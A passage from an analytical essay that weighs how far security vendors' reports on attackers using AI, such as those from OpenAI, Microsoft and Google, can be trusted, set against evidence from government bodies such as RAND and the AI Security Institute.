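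In October, OpenAI described another Russian campaign, which ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published material seemed to be original work by local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. A reader told only that the operators used ChatGPT might have assumed that it wrote all the material. Microsoft's March report doesn't separate AI's contribution from people's work, so a reader can't tell how much of Coral Sleet's or Jasper Sleet's success came from AI.

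#### Why agreement proves less than it seems to

Four large companies reached similar conclusions, but not independently. Microsoft relied on other companies' public reports for its passage on malware that calls an AI model, and Verizon included some of Anthropic's results in its annual study. A claim that appears in three reports may therefore rest on a single piece of evidence.

The companies also miss many of the same attackers, especially those who run downloaded models on their own machines. That gap matters more as those models improve. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. On that estimate, an attacker could probably download a model at the end of 2026 that is about as capable as the ones that solved RAND's challenges in April.

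This blind spot could lead the companies to underestimate attackers' use of AI. They could also overestimate its effects, because none of them shows how attackers without AI did over the same period.

### Reasons to distrust the reports

A sceptic can make a good case against all of this, because security companies choose which attacks to describe and then sell protection against them. An attack that uses AI also gets more attention than a guessed password. Google published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) on the same day as its November report, and presented the shift to autonomous attacks together with its own AI defence product. According to Coker, Microsoft used its Digital Defense Report to urge companies to invest in AI-based defences. Most of the recommendations in Microsoft's March report name its own products.

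Outsiders can check very little of the evidence. Microsoft published two CVs and some fragments of code in March, but no prompts, dates or numbers of victims. Tracing a figure to its source can also raise doubts. The 54% click rate, for example, almost certainly came from an academic experiment.

The sceptic can also quote Microsoft. In a passage on identity in the Digital Defense Report, the company's own testers, who break into systems to find weaknesses, wrote that "Most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI" and blamed accounts with too much access. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a round-up of research from around the Black Hat security conference, says AI increases speed and scale without replacing the methods defenders already face. If the attacks are familiar and the usual precautions still work, the sceptic might conclude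 that "AI-enabled" is mostly a label that helps to sell software.

The best reply starts with evidence from organisations that have nothing to sell. The British government paid for RAND's trial, and RAND published both the disappointing result and the alarming one. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are part of the same government, and the Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in December. Government agencies can exaggerate too, but they don't earn more when companies buy security software.

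The sceptic's argument also applies to some claims more than others. Choosing dramatic examples gives a false impression of how common something is, but one genuine example is enough to show that it is possible. The attacker who breached 14 companies with vague instructions is such an example, even if a journalist chose the story for its drama. The method's familiarity is also little help to a victim if the attacker could never have used it without an agent.

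The sceptic is therefore right that no company has shown what proportion of attacks involve AI, or how many wouldn't have happened without it. Phrases such as "industrial-scale" don't answer either question. But the sceptic is largely wrong to doubt that AI can make attacks faster and easier, since the evidence for this no longer depends on trusting a vendor.

As a partial remedy, Aguirre and colleagues propose that AI developers and threat intelligence teams build a widely accessible database linking misuse of AI to malicious activity. A company that runs a model could record what an attacker asked for, and an investigator could record what happened to the victim. With enough matched cases, researchers could start to count how often AI's help led to a successful attack, although attackers who run their own models would still be missing from the data.
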